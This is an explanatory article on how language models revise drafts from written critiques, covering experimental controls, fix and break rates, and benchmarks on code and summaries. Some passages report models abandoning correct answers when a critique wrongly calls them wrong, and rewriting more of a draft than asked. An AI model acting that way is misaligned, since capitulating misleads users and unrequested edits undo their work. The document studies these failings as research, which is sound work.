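# Whether language models can faithfully use written critiques to revise their outputs

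## What it means to revise from a critique

A language model is a computer program that responds to requests by writing text, such as a summary of an article, a piece of code, or the answer to a mathematics problem. Its first attempt, the draft, is often wrong or incomplete. A common remedy is to return the draft to the model with a written comment, the critique, and ask for a better version, the revision. Many papers call the critique "feedback" and the revision a "refinement".

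*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the task was to describe the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The draft placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision placed the story in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and kept the rest of the draft almost unchanged. The word "Minecraft" comes from the story, whose narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve", and not from the critique, so a reviser with only the draft and the critique could not have supplied it.

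In symbols, a request $x$ leads to a draft $y_0$, a critic writes a critique $c$ of it, and the model then draws a revision $y_1$ from the distribution

$$p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c),$$

the probabilities that it assigns to possible texts given all three. The request holds the facts and the requirements. The draft is the text that the revision should mostly keep. Without $c$, what remains is $p(y_1 \mid x, y_0)$, a direct revision, which researchers use as a comparison because models can repair some drafts with no help. When the exchange runs over several rounds, as in the set-up of Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, the model conditions on every earlier draft and critique as well.

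Since the revision $y_1$ is sampled at random, the same critique can lead to a successful revision on one attempt and a failed one on the next. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) sampled twenty revisions for each critique and kept the one that scored as most similar to the critique.

### Author, critic and reviser

The exchange involves three jobs: writing the draft, criticising it and revising it. In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) compare the model that writes the draft to a patient, the critic to the doctor who makes the diagnosis, and the reviser to the treatment. The comparison is a little loose, since treatment can also mean retraining the model that wrote the draft. The critic can be a person, the same model that wrote the draft, another model, or a tool such as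 an interpreter that runs a program and reports errors.

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to do all three jobs and also to judge whether a given critique is valid. Other researchers split the jobs between models so that they can tell which model caused a bad revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model solve problems and a second, with access to the right answers, write the critiques. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave the jobs to models of different sizes and found that using too small a reviser does far more damage than using a small critic.

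A revision can be faithful to its critique and still be wrong, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The task was to plan a morning of meetings. The draft gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and scheduled part of Nancy's meeting outside the hours when she was free. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size) identified only the problem with Ronald's meeting, while a critic with 32 billion identified both. A reviser that fixed only the error the small critic identified would still produce a plan that fails. A revision can also be right without being faithful, if the model discards the draft and happens to solve the problem from scratch.

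### A one-line repair

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example. The task is to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. In the one sample case provided, the function should return 37 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7.

The draft sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. It returns the correct answer, 37, on the sample case because every number there is positive. On the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 8, it returns −2, but the correct answer is 15.

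According to the critique, the code sums the smallest three numbers instead of the smallest three *positive* numbers, and it needs to ignore negatives and zero. The revision adds one line before the sort to remove them, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

### What the reviser has to get right

A programmer making that repair would have to understand the comment, judge whether it is right, find the lines it concerns, make the change, and leave the rest alone. A language model writes out a new version from beginning to end and need not go through anything like these steps, so they are better treated as conditions on the result. Each condition can fail while the others hold, and it helps to name each failure.

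**Understanding the critique.** A model can fail at this step by misreading the critique. The critique of the Python function is plain, but comments between colleagues usually aren't. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 900 comments that software reviewers wrote on proposed code. One comment was about a short loop that built a list of Python versions, 3.7 to 3.10. Without naming a line, the reviewer expressed a preference for typing out the versions, unless the project could pull them from a configuration file, and wondered whether the tests could also cover 3.11. The developer typed out five versions, 3.7 to 3.11, treating the remark about 3.11 as a request and not acting on the one about the configuration file. *Intention is All You Need* (2025) also describes developers as working out the reviewer's intention before they change the code.

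Critiques from ordinary users are no easier to follow. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some participants said they knew what they wanted but not how to phrase it so the model would understand.

Revising from a critique includes judging whether the critique is right, because critics make mistakes. Suppose a critique of the repaired function insisted that zero is a positive number. A reviser that complied would break a working program. Giving up a right answer because a critique wrongly calls it wrong is known here as capitulation. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures it in a chemistry model. When told that its answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its incorrect ones. It seems to have treated the message as an order to change the answer.

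A reviser should respond to a critique by rechecking the work. *ReCrit* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked how many peaks a certain cube-shaped molecule shows in a carbon NMR spectrum, a standard way of counting distinct carbon positions. The model first answered 3. When the user asked it to verify this, it rechecked the molecule's symmetry, which it had overestimated, and corrected the answer to 5. If its first answer had been 5, the same request should not have changed it.

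A reviser can understand a comment and still change the wrong lines. This error, mislocation, is unlikely in a three-line function but easier to make in longer code. Lin and colleagues tested for it separately. They asked models to revise code and also to answer multiple-choice questions about what type of change the reviewer wanted, which lines it concerned, and which of several revisions carried it out. Across the 72 open models they tested, the question about lines tended to be the hardest. When the revision from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, did not match the developer's own, the model had also failed the question about lines 93.0% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the question about the type of change. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 46.3% for lines and 37.4% for type of change.

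Those numbers don't establish what caused the revisions to fail. Llama-3.1-70B failed at least one of the questions in 76.5% of the cases where its revision missed, but also in 49.0% of the cases where its revision matched the developer's exactly. For the smallest model, the two rates were 99.8% and 99.6%, so the questions barely distinguish its good revisions from its bad ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the code in training. The scoring was also strict, because a model got credit only if it chose the right answer under every possible ordering of the options, which for four options means all 24 orderings.

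A reviser can have all of the above and still make the change badly. Choi and colleagues describe models that ignore the critique and repeat the old mistake, and models that apply the critique at the place it identifies but then make new errors further on. Jiang and colleagues also found models ignoring critiques and repeating mistakes, even when the critique was clear and accurate. Some revisions address only part of a critique.

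A revision of the Python function can be nearly right and still return the wrong number. If it picks the three smallest numbers before testing which are positive, it returns 3 on the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 8, because it drops two of the three numbers without replacing them. If it tests first but uses "at least zero" instead of "above zero", it returns 7. The second error could just as easily come from misreading the comment as from a slip in writing the code, and the code would not show which. This is a general problem in studying revisions, because even though the steps are distinct in theory, a wrong output does not always show which one failed.

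Revising from a critique includes leaving the rest of the draft alone. A model over-edits when it changes more of the draft than the correction needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) plants known bugs in 400 working programs, so that the smallest sufficient repair is known in advance, and finds that even strong models often fix the bug with a much larger rewrite. The rewritten program may pass every test, but someone has to reread all of it. In a small user study by Choi and colleagues, 15 people, all of whom had written research papers, used a model to improve summaries of papers they knew. Participants complained that the model altered parts they had not mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted.

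Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they hired people to write model repairs. They asked for as few edits as possible and threw out any repair whose edit distance from the draft (the number of single-character changes between them) was at least half the length of the longer version.

Even the one-line repair changes more than the critique asked for. The draft reorders the list that the caller passed in, while the repaired function sorts a copy and leaves the caller's list untouched. That is probably an improvement, but it would affect a program that relied on the old behaviour.

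### Why it matters

People steer models by replying to them. In the pilot study reported in *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% of conversations went beyond the first exchange, as did 80.0% of those about coding and debugging. Some of the further messages must have been new questions rather than critiques. But participants reported a failure in 30.0% of the longer conversations and 12.0% of the single-exchange ones, which is consistent with many people writing again because something went wrong.

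Users' comments also give the model information that it would not work out by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. They had models revise each reply with and without the user's comment. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, did so in 53% with the comment and 26% without it.

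The exact figures may be unreliable, because another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and on these real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on replies in which the researchers had planted errors, and the comment still helped both models there, so the direction of the result seems reliable. Even with the user's comment, the smaller model left nearly half of the real complaints unresolved.

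After a bad revision in a chat, the user has to send another message. A bad revision can do more harm when it becomes training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two uses by persistence, because a critique used in conversation affects one episode, while a critique used in training changes the model for every later user.

Imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the most concrete example of revising from a critique. People write critiques of a model's drafts, a model uses them to revise the drafts, and a filter selects which revisions to keep. The researchers then fine-tune a model (train it further) to produce the selected revision from the request alone, so that it should write the better version the first time.

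The quality of the training examples then depends on the reviser and the filter. In the code version of the method, Chen and colleagues used a reviser trained for the purpose and added only programs that passed their tests to the training set. Summaries have no such tests. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model choose the best of five revisions by judging whether each improved the draft in line with the critique. People who checked summaries chosen this way found that 57.4% incorporated the critique's most important point. If the rate was similar in the training set, more than two in five examples lacked the main correction that a person had written.

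## How to test whether a revision used the critique

Suppose a model's program fails its tests, someone writes a critique, and the model's next version passes. The model may have ignored the critique and solved the task afresh, or had better luck on a second try. Or the critique may have contained the answer, and the model copied it.

Chen and colleagues read critiques by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and found that many were irrelevant, wrong or mere praise ("Great job!"). The model's revisions were often correct anyway.

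An improvement after feedback can come entirely from the luck of extra attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 378 short Python tasks, allowing up to eight retries after each failure. The share of tasks solved rose from 56.6% to 68.8% when the retry prompt included the failed program and its test results. It rose to 74.9% when the prompt repeated the original request without mentioning the failure.

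*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) reproduces an example of copying from an exchange between several models about a contest problem. The draft gave the possible answers as the even numbers from 0 to 1024. A reviewer's "correction" was just the finished answer, the even numbers from 0 to 1022, and the system replaced the draft with it. The result was right, but no model had to work out what was wrong with the draft.

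To rule such explanations out, researchers change or remove the critique and see what happens to the revisions.

### Swapping in an unrelated critique

Chen and colleagues tested whether the code model CodeGen-Mono 6.1B used critiques when revising its programs. They took tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts, and for each task, people wrote a critique of one failed program. The model then revised the programs twice, once with the right critiques and once with the critiques shuffled among the tasks.

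They scored the revisions by pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. If a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. One right program in 30, for instance, gives a pass@10 of one third.

With the right critiques, pass@10 was 13.8%. Shuffling the critiques so that they no longer matched the drafts reduced pass@10 to 4.0% and pass@1 from 2.0% to 0.4%. The model did use the critiques, since most of its successes disappeared when they were shuffled. However, it failed on most tasks even with a good critique.

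The drop may overstate what the right critiques contributed, because an unrelated critique can make the revision worse. A model told to fix a loop in a program that has no loop might make changes it would not otherwise have made. Later experiments therefore use placebos that resemble the real critique more closely. Verma's placebo tells the model only that the program was wrong. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, keeps the failed program, the template and the number of bullet points, but replaces the facts from running the program with generic text. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) keeps the template and the quantities in the feedback but randomly reassigns which inputs and faults they refer to.

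The results conflict. In Verma's three models, real test output improved on the bare notice by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. İşcan tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 15 more cases with the real facts than with the generic text, but the difference reversed in a small separate sample, so it is not strong evidence.

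Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran several of these comparisons on the same problems. Models wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs and report errors. Li and Li held each failed proof fixed, varied the rest of the prompt, and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts passed. Some prompts contained wrong error messages, which were taken from other problems either at random or matched for type of error and length.

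| In the prompt, besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to prove it, nothing about a failure | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its own error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a random wrong message | 26 | 16 |
| The failed proof and a matched wrong message | 27 | 12 |

Qwen solved 18 problems from the failed proof alone, and 22 more when it also had the right error message. With wrong messages it solved 8 or 9 more, so some of the gain may come from having any error message. DeepSeek-Prover showed no sign of using the messages. Qwen's gain was also rather narrow, because most of it came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used obsolete Lean syntax. Often the only useful information in the critique was that the syntax was out of date.

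A more direct test is to vary the critique by degrees. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) held a text fixed, asked models to add or remove an exact number of words, and compared the requested change with the actual change. If a model follows the critique, the two should match across the whole range. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request they tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20. The method is hard to extend beyond length, since few real comments include a number that can be varied.

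### Leaving the critique out

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions made with and without a critique, using replies in which they had planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing safety condition. The larger of their two models fixed 95.6% of the errors with the critique and 86.3% without it, so it didn't need the critique to fix most of them. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with the critique and 42.7% without it.

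The larger model gained 9.3 points from the critique and the smaller one gained 35.2. Comparing these raw gains exaggerates the smaller model's ability to use critiques, because the larger model had much less left to fix. As a share of the errors each model missed when working alone, the gains were 68% for the larger model and 61% for the smaller.

Saunders and colleagues used the same control on summaries. Revisions made with a critique appeared to beat direct revisions only when the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it scored as most helpful.

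Even a direct revision involves some feedback, because a request to improve a draft suggests that something is wrong with it. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against a checklist, partly avoids this problem in a setting where the critique covers only some of the items that the answer failed. Evaluators can then compare repairs to the items in the critique with repairs to the items left out, all within a single revision.

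### Starting again

The remaining test is whether the model would have done as well by discarding the draft and starting over. Saunders and colleagues compared their revisions with the best of eight fresh answers, which took about as much computation. Revising with selected critiques did about as well as the fresh answers, and choosing the best of several direct revisions looked better than either. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) divides the pass rate from repairing programs by that from independent samples at the same budget. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the ratio was not reliably above 1, especially at small budgets.

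Giving two methods the same budget can mean allowing them the same number of attempts, the same total number of tokens (pieces of words), or the same number of tokens written by the model. In a longer experiment, Li and Li allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it repaired its work with its failed proofs and their error messages in view, and in 62.8% when it started over each time, though 11 problems are too few to be sure of that difference. Each repair attempt also required the model to read about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a limit of 200,000 total tokens, repair trailed by 25.9 points. With a limit of 20,000 written tokens, the two methods were level.

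A model can use a critique and still do worse than fresh samples. In the table, Qwen clearly benefits from the right error message, but it solves fewer problems with it (40) than with no information about the failure (45). Seeing the failed proof hurts more than the message helps. Verma attributes this kind of loss to anchoring. With the earlier program in the prompt, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% without it. İşcan's models solved 26 cases whether they revised or sampled afresh.

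These three experiments used models of at most 27 billion parameters, and in Verma's, showing the failed program hurt less as the models got better, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. Fresh sampling also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker does that automatically, but someone improving a summary would have to read all eight versions.

### Checking critiques for the answer

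A critique is particularly likely to leak the answer when the critic knows it, as in *Feedback Friction* by Jiang and colleagues. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes controls for this. One removes every point of the critique that contains the reference answer, unless the draft already contained that answer. Another supplies only the answer. A third replaces the critique with a generic instruction to check the reasoning and redo it. Comparing them separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation.

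Feedback that gives away the answer can change a test's results. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) reports on human students who revised their answers after feedback. When the researchers excluded feedback that gave away the answer, two of the differences between types of feedback were no longer statistically significant, although the main conclusion held.

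Searching a critique for the literal answer will miss cases where the critique gives every step but the last. When answers are short, it may be impossible to distinguish using a critique from copying the answer it contains. In one of the tasks that Saunders and colleagues built, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a typical critique is that the answer to question 2 should be A, which the model can follow only by copying that answer.

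A critic can also bypass the draft by solving the problem first and writing the critique afterwards. *RealCritic* (2025), which grades critiques by the corrections they lead to, uses a model to flag critics that do this.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Most of these experiments start only from wrong drafts, so they cannot show what critiques do to right ones. With both kinds of draft there are four possible transitions: wrong to right, right to wrong, right to right and wrong to wrong. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between them. In *ReCrit*, one version of the model Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.5% on chemistry questions both before and after a critique, because 3.5% of the answers went from wrong to right and another 3.5% went from right to wrong.

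Those are shares of all questions. The fix rate $f$, the share of wrong drafts that become right, and the break rate $b$, the share of right drafts that become wrong, are usually more informative. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. The introduction to *ReCrit* reports that the larger Qwen3-max abandoned 6.98% of its initially correct biology answers, but according to the results table, that figure is a share of all questions. Since 51.16% of the drafts were right, the break rate was about 13.6%.

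Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the drafts. After revision, the right answers consist of the right drafts that survived, $a_0(1-b)$, and the wrong drafts that the model fixed, $(1-a_0)f$. Accuracy after revision is therefore

$$a_1 = a_0(1-b) + (1-a_0)f.$$

Subtracting $a_0$ gives the change, $(1-a_0)f - a_0b$, which is fixes minus breaks. It is zero when

$$a_0 = \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

Revision raises accuracy when the drafts' accuracy is below this break-even point and lowers it when the drafts' accuracy is above, because there are then too few wrong drafts to correct to make up for the correct ones that revision makes wrong.

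In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) told a model the location of its first mistake in a puzzle task. Revision corrected 43.92% of wrong drafts ($f$) and spoiled 6.67% of right ones ($b$). At these rates, if half the drafts are right, revision raises accuracy from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9333 + 0.5 × 0.4392, or 68.6%. If 99% are right, revision lowers accuracy to 92.8%. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when 0.4392 / 0.5059, or about 87%, of drafts are right.

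The 87% figure is rough because the sample had only 45 right drafts, so a break rate of 6.67% means three broken answers. With two, the break-even point would be 91%, and with four, 83%. The 99% case also assumes that $f$ and $b$ stay the same when the drafts improve, which is doubtful because the few errors left by a very accurate model are probably the hard ones.

Some real models start below the break-even point and others start above it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula and measured its terms for 11 models that reconsidered their answers without a critique. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B started at 71.0% accuracy, below its break-even point of about 84%, and rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, above its break-even point of about 88%, and fell to 92.1%.

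If $f$ and $b$ stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy toward the break-even point, $f/(f+b)$, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by $1-b-f$. With the puzzle figures that factor is 0.49, so a model starting at 50% accuracy would reach 68.6%, then 77.8%, then 82.4%, and would never pass 87%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that curves of this kind closely matched five rounds of actual revision, again without outside critiques.

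A high fix rate does not show that the critique caused the fixes, so one has to measure $f$ again under one of the controls and compare the two values. $b$ needs the same comparison, since some right answers would become wrong on any second attempt.

### What each measure misses

All of this requires a way to decide whether a revision succeeded. Program tests are the most objective way, but they check only how a program behaves, so they cannot distinguish a repair from a complete rewrite or show whether variable names became clearer. They also miss some errors, as the single sample case did with the faulty function for adding up the three lowest positive numbers. To guard against this, İşcan counted a repair as successful only if it also passed a second set of tests that were not in the prompt.

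Comparing a model's revision with a human's edit works for requests that no test covers, but it treats one person's solution as the only good one. In the code review about Python versions, a model that took the list from a configuration file, as the reviewer had allowed, would have been marked wrong. Studies in software companies sometimes use a cruder measure, whether someone closed the comment thread, but people can close a thread even if nobody changed the code.

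Edit distance does not show whether a change was right. Replacing `>=` with `>` can be an entire repair, while a long rewrite can leave the original bug in place. The measure is most useful for detecting retries that nearly copy the draft and revisions that start over. It is more informative when the smallest sufficient repair is known, as in *When Models Edit Too Much*.

The other option is to ask a person or a model whether the revision followed the critique. This works for almost any request, but the judge sees only the result and cannot tell whether the critique caused it. In the experiment with planted errors, a judge that could see the critique found that 86.3% of direct revisions addressed it, although the model that wrote them had never received the critique.

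Asking a judge to pick the better of two revisions is a worse test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the larger model fixed the planted error only when given the critique. A strong model judge, comparing the two versions without seeing the critique, preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, though the labels for which version had fixed the problem were unreliable there.

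## What the critique says and who wrote it

A critique can identify what is wrong with a draft, give the correction, or both. If it only identifies the error, the model must also work out how to fix it. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, asked people to write the description of the error and the correction separately, and tested how much each helped.

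### Explanations and instructions

The DeFacto dataset contains 2,561 short summaries of news articles, all generated by PEGASUS, a summarization model from 2020. Annotators compared each summary with its article and found factual errors in 71.1% of them. The most common error was adding information that was not in the article. For every faulty summary, the annotator explained the error, picked out a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for fixing the error, and then edited the summary with as few changes as possible. The researchers supplied templates for the instructions, and most instructions were simple requests to remove or replace something.

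One article reported that the BBC had denied faking a scene in which snakes chase an iguana. The summary added that the scene came from *Planet Earth II*. That is true, but the article did not mention the series, and a summary counts as factual here only if the article supports all of it. The annotator explained this, wrote an instruction to remove the information about *Planet Earth II*, and deleted "in Planet Earth II" from the summary.

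Liu and colleagues then trained T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, to reproduce the annotators' edits. They trained separate versions on different inputs and scored the results with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If a revision has $m$ words, the human edit has $n$, and they have $s$ words in common, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 100 \times \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

The score runs from 0, for two texts with no words in common, to 100, for two with exactly the same words. In the iguana example, the draft has 18 words and the human edit keeps 14 of them, so the draft scores 100 × 28/32, or 87.5, before any correction. A score therefore means little unless compared with that of the unedited draft, which averaged 76.0 across the test set.

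ROUGE does not measure whether a summary is true, so the researchers also used DAE, which automatically measures how well the article supports the relations between words in the summary. The best possible DAE score is 1.

| What the editor received | ROUGE-1 against the human edit | Factuality (DAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the unedited draft) | 76.0 | 0.704 |
| Article and draft | 77.0 | 0.835 |
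| Article, draft and explanation | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| Article, draft and instruction | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| Article, draft, explanation and instruction | 89.2 | 0.911 |
| Draft and instruction, without the article | 87.5 | 0.857 |

The human edits have a DAE score of 0.905, so the editor with an instruction did about as well as the people it learned from.

The explanation improved factuality almost as much as the instruction did, but it produced revisions much less similar to the human edit. Two models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This is likely because most errors can be fixed in more than one way. An editor told that a name is unsupported can delete it or replace it with the right one, and either fix makes the summary factual. The instruction also specifies which fix the annotator chose, and the editor's ROUGE score is higher when it makes the same choice. Annotators differ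 in their choices too, and when several of them edited the same summaries, their edits scored only 71.8 against each other on average.

Much of the instruction's advantage therefore comes from information about one person's preference. That information is still useful, because the person who writes a critique usually wants their preferred repair, not just any correct one.

To check the automatic scores, Liu and colleagues asked people to rate 100 revisions from the editor that received the article, the draft and the instruction. By majority vote, 97% of the revisions were more factual than the drafts and 91% followed the instruction. Those rates are high for a 2022 model, but the task was easy because the texts were very short, the instructions came from templates, and the model had trained on about 700 examples of the same task.

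### When a model writes the instructions

Liu and colleagues also trained a second copy of T0pp to write the instructions, and gave its instructions to the editor in place of the human ones. ROUGE-1 fell to 75.1, lower than the editor's score with no critique and slightly lower than the unedited draft's. Factuality still rose a little, from 0.835 without a critique to 0.859.

The model's instructions are more useful than their low ROUGE score suggests. Annotators inspected 100 of them and judged 24% equivalent to the human instruction, but 39% useful for correcting the error and another 31% partly useful. Some of the model's instructions described a sound repair that the annotator hadn't chosen. About three in ten were no help, which is a more serious problem than the low ROUGE score.

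The researchers also tried larger models as critics, without any special training. For 23.9% of the summaries, GPT-3.5's output was that no editing was needed, although every summary contained an error. With GPT-4's instructions, the editor's ROUGE-1 score dropped to 63.6, and the two measures of factuality gave conflicting results. DAE was 0.860, well below the 0.904 from human instructions. But QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and checks the answers against the article, was 2.60 with GPT-4's instructions and 2.47 with the human ones. It is therefore hard to tell which critic was better at making summaries true. The human instructions were clearly better at producing the edit a human wanted, but they had an unfair advantage because the same person wrote both the instruction and the edit.

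### How specific a critique needs to be

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested vaguer critiques in their experiment with planted errors. They planted some of the errors by removing a crucial detail from an answer. For example, a correct answer might give a database command that deletes inactive accounts, `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`, and the faulty draft would cut it to `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account. The vaguest critique of this draft would be that it is wrong, a more specific one would be that the command also deletes active accounts, and the most specific would be an instruction to restore the missing condition.

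The table gives the share of planted errors that each model fixed.

| Critique | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The draft is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models improved even when told only that something was wrong. For Qwen, this added about 10 points, naming the problem added another 6, and supplying the fix added 15 more, nearly half of the total gain. Gemini gained about 3 points at each step.

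Naming the problem removed 30% of Gemini's remaining errors and 16% of Qwen's. Supplying the fix then removed 39% of the errors Gemini had left and 44% of Qwen's. Qwen, the smaller model, benefited less than Gemini from a diagnosis but about as much from a ready-made fix, as one would expect if working out a repair takes more skill than carrying one out. The evidence is thin, because the researchers tested the two vaguer critiques on only 400 drafts, and Gemini's 30% reduction represents about a dozen revisions.

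All of these critiques were accurate, because the model that wrote them had also planted the errors. *FeedEval* (2026) compares good and bad critiques by sorting model-written feedback on student essays by quality. Three education experts rated the better group 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness in revision and the worse group 1.30. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B, then revised 300 essays with each kind, and the experts preferred the revision from the better feedback 70.3% of the time. So even a very small model benefits from a better critique. But in three cases out of ten the experts preferred the revision from feedback they considered almost useless, which is more often than the wide gap in ratings might suggest.

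A perfect critique does not guarantee a good revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* used one set of fixed rules both to write the critique and to judge the result, so the critique was always correct and complete. The 19 model configurations tested still varied widely in how well they revised, and in failed attempts the models often returned to versions they had already tried.

### Test results and comments on code

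A critique of code can come from a machine or a person. A compiler reports that a program is malformed, a test reports that it returned the wrong value, and a colleague might explain why. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of these three kinds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten rounds of revision for each.

Each of the nine combinations of feedback included compiler messages. They differed in whether the model saw results from none, some or all of the tests, and in whether it received no written comment, a "novice" comment or an "expert" one. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of comment. For the novice comments, it mostly put the automated feedback into words. For the expert comments, it compared the program with a correct reference solution and described what had to change. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved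 with each combination.

| Test results | Written comment | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.0 | 35.2 | 21.8 |
| None | Novice | 46.0 | 35.2 | 21.8 |
| None | Expert | 89.7 | 82.8 | 61.7 |
| Some | None | 60.3 | 37.7 | 22.9 |
| Some | Novice | 61.9 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| Some | Expert | 91.1 | 82.5 | 53.9 |
| All | None | 70.5 | 37.5 | 23.0 |
| All | Novice | 72.5 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
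| All | Expert | 92.5 | 83.1 | 55.2 |

Compiler messages made no difference to these models, whose first attempts had already solved 46.0%, 35.2% and 21.8% of the problems. Their mistakes were in what the programs did, which a compiler doesn't check. The novice had nothing to contribute because there were only compiler messages to put into words.

Results from all the tests raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points, but DeepSeek-Coder's by only 2.3 and CodeLlama's by 1.2. When the novice restated the same results in ordinary language, DeepSeek-Coder gained a further 10.7 points and CodeLlama 7.5, while GPT-4 gained only 2.0. The novice added little information, so the two smaller models seem to have had difficulty interpreting raw test output.

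Some of the improvement with test results may come from having ten more attempts, since the benchmark has no comparison with fresh programs. That doesn't affect comparisons between the novice and the expert, because models had the same number of rounds with each.

The expert comments had by far the largest effect, but they are also the hardest to interpret because the critic could see the correct solution. Han and colleagues checked that GPT-4o did not leak the reference code, but a critic can reveal most of a solution without writing any code. The scores are consistent with this. GPT-4o solved 50.8% of the problems on its first attempt and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B only 35.2%, yet with expert comments and no test results they reached 82.3% and 82.8%. Since the much weaker model caught up, the critiques probably supplied much of the solution. Few human reviewers have a correct solution in front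 of them, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a model would achieve with a typical expert's comments.

More feedback sometimes lowered the share of problems a model solved. CodeLlama solved 61.7% with expert comments alone and 55.2% when it also saw all the test results. Qwen1.5-32B, a larger model, fell from 75.9% to 57.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex feedback.

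Training can also fit a model too closely to one kind of critique. ReflectionCoder-DS-6.7B is DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with extra training on full test results and novice-style comments. It scored higher than the original when given that combination (50.4% against 48.2%), but lower when given expert comments alone (79.1% against 82.8%).

*FeedbackEval* (2025) makes a similar comparison on faulty programs. According to a replication, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), *FeedbackEval* covers 394 Python tasks and 3,736 faulty versions, some with planted errors and others from models' failed attempts. Mixed feedback led to the most repairs. Test results and expert-style comments from a model also worked well, while compiler messages and a generic request to repair the program helped moderately.

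The least effective feedback in *FeedbackEval* was ungrounded suggestions from a model in the role of a "skilled" programmer. These did worse than the generic request, which contained no diagnosis. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, each extra detail helped because it was true. When the critic is guessing, a detailed critique can be worse than a vague one because it can send the reviser to the wrong part of the program instead of leaving it free to look for the error.

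### Replacing the critic

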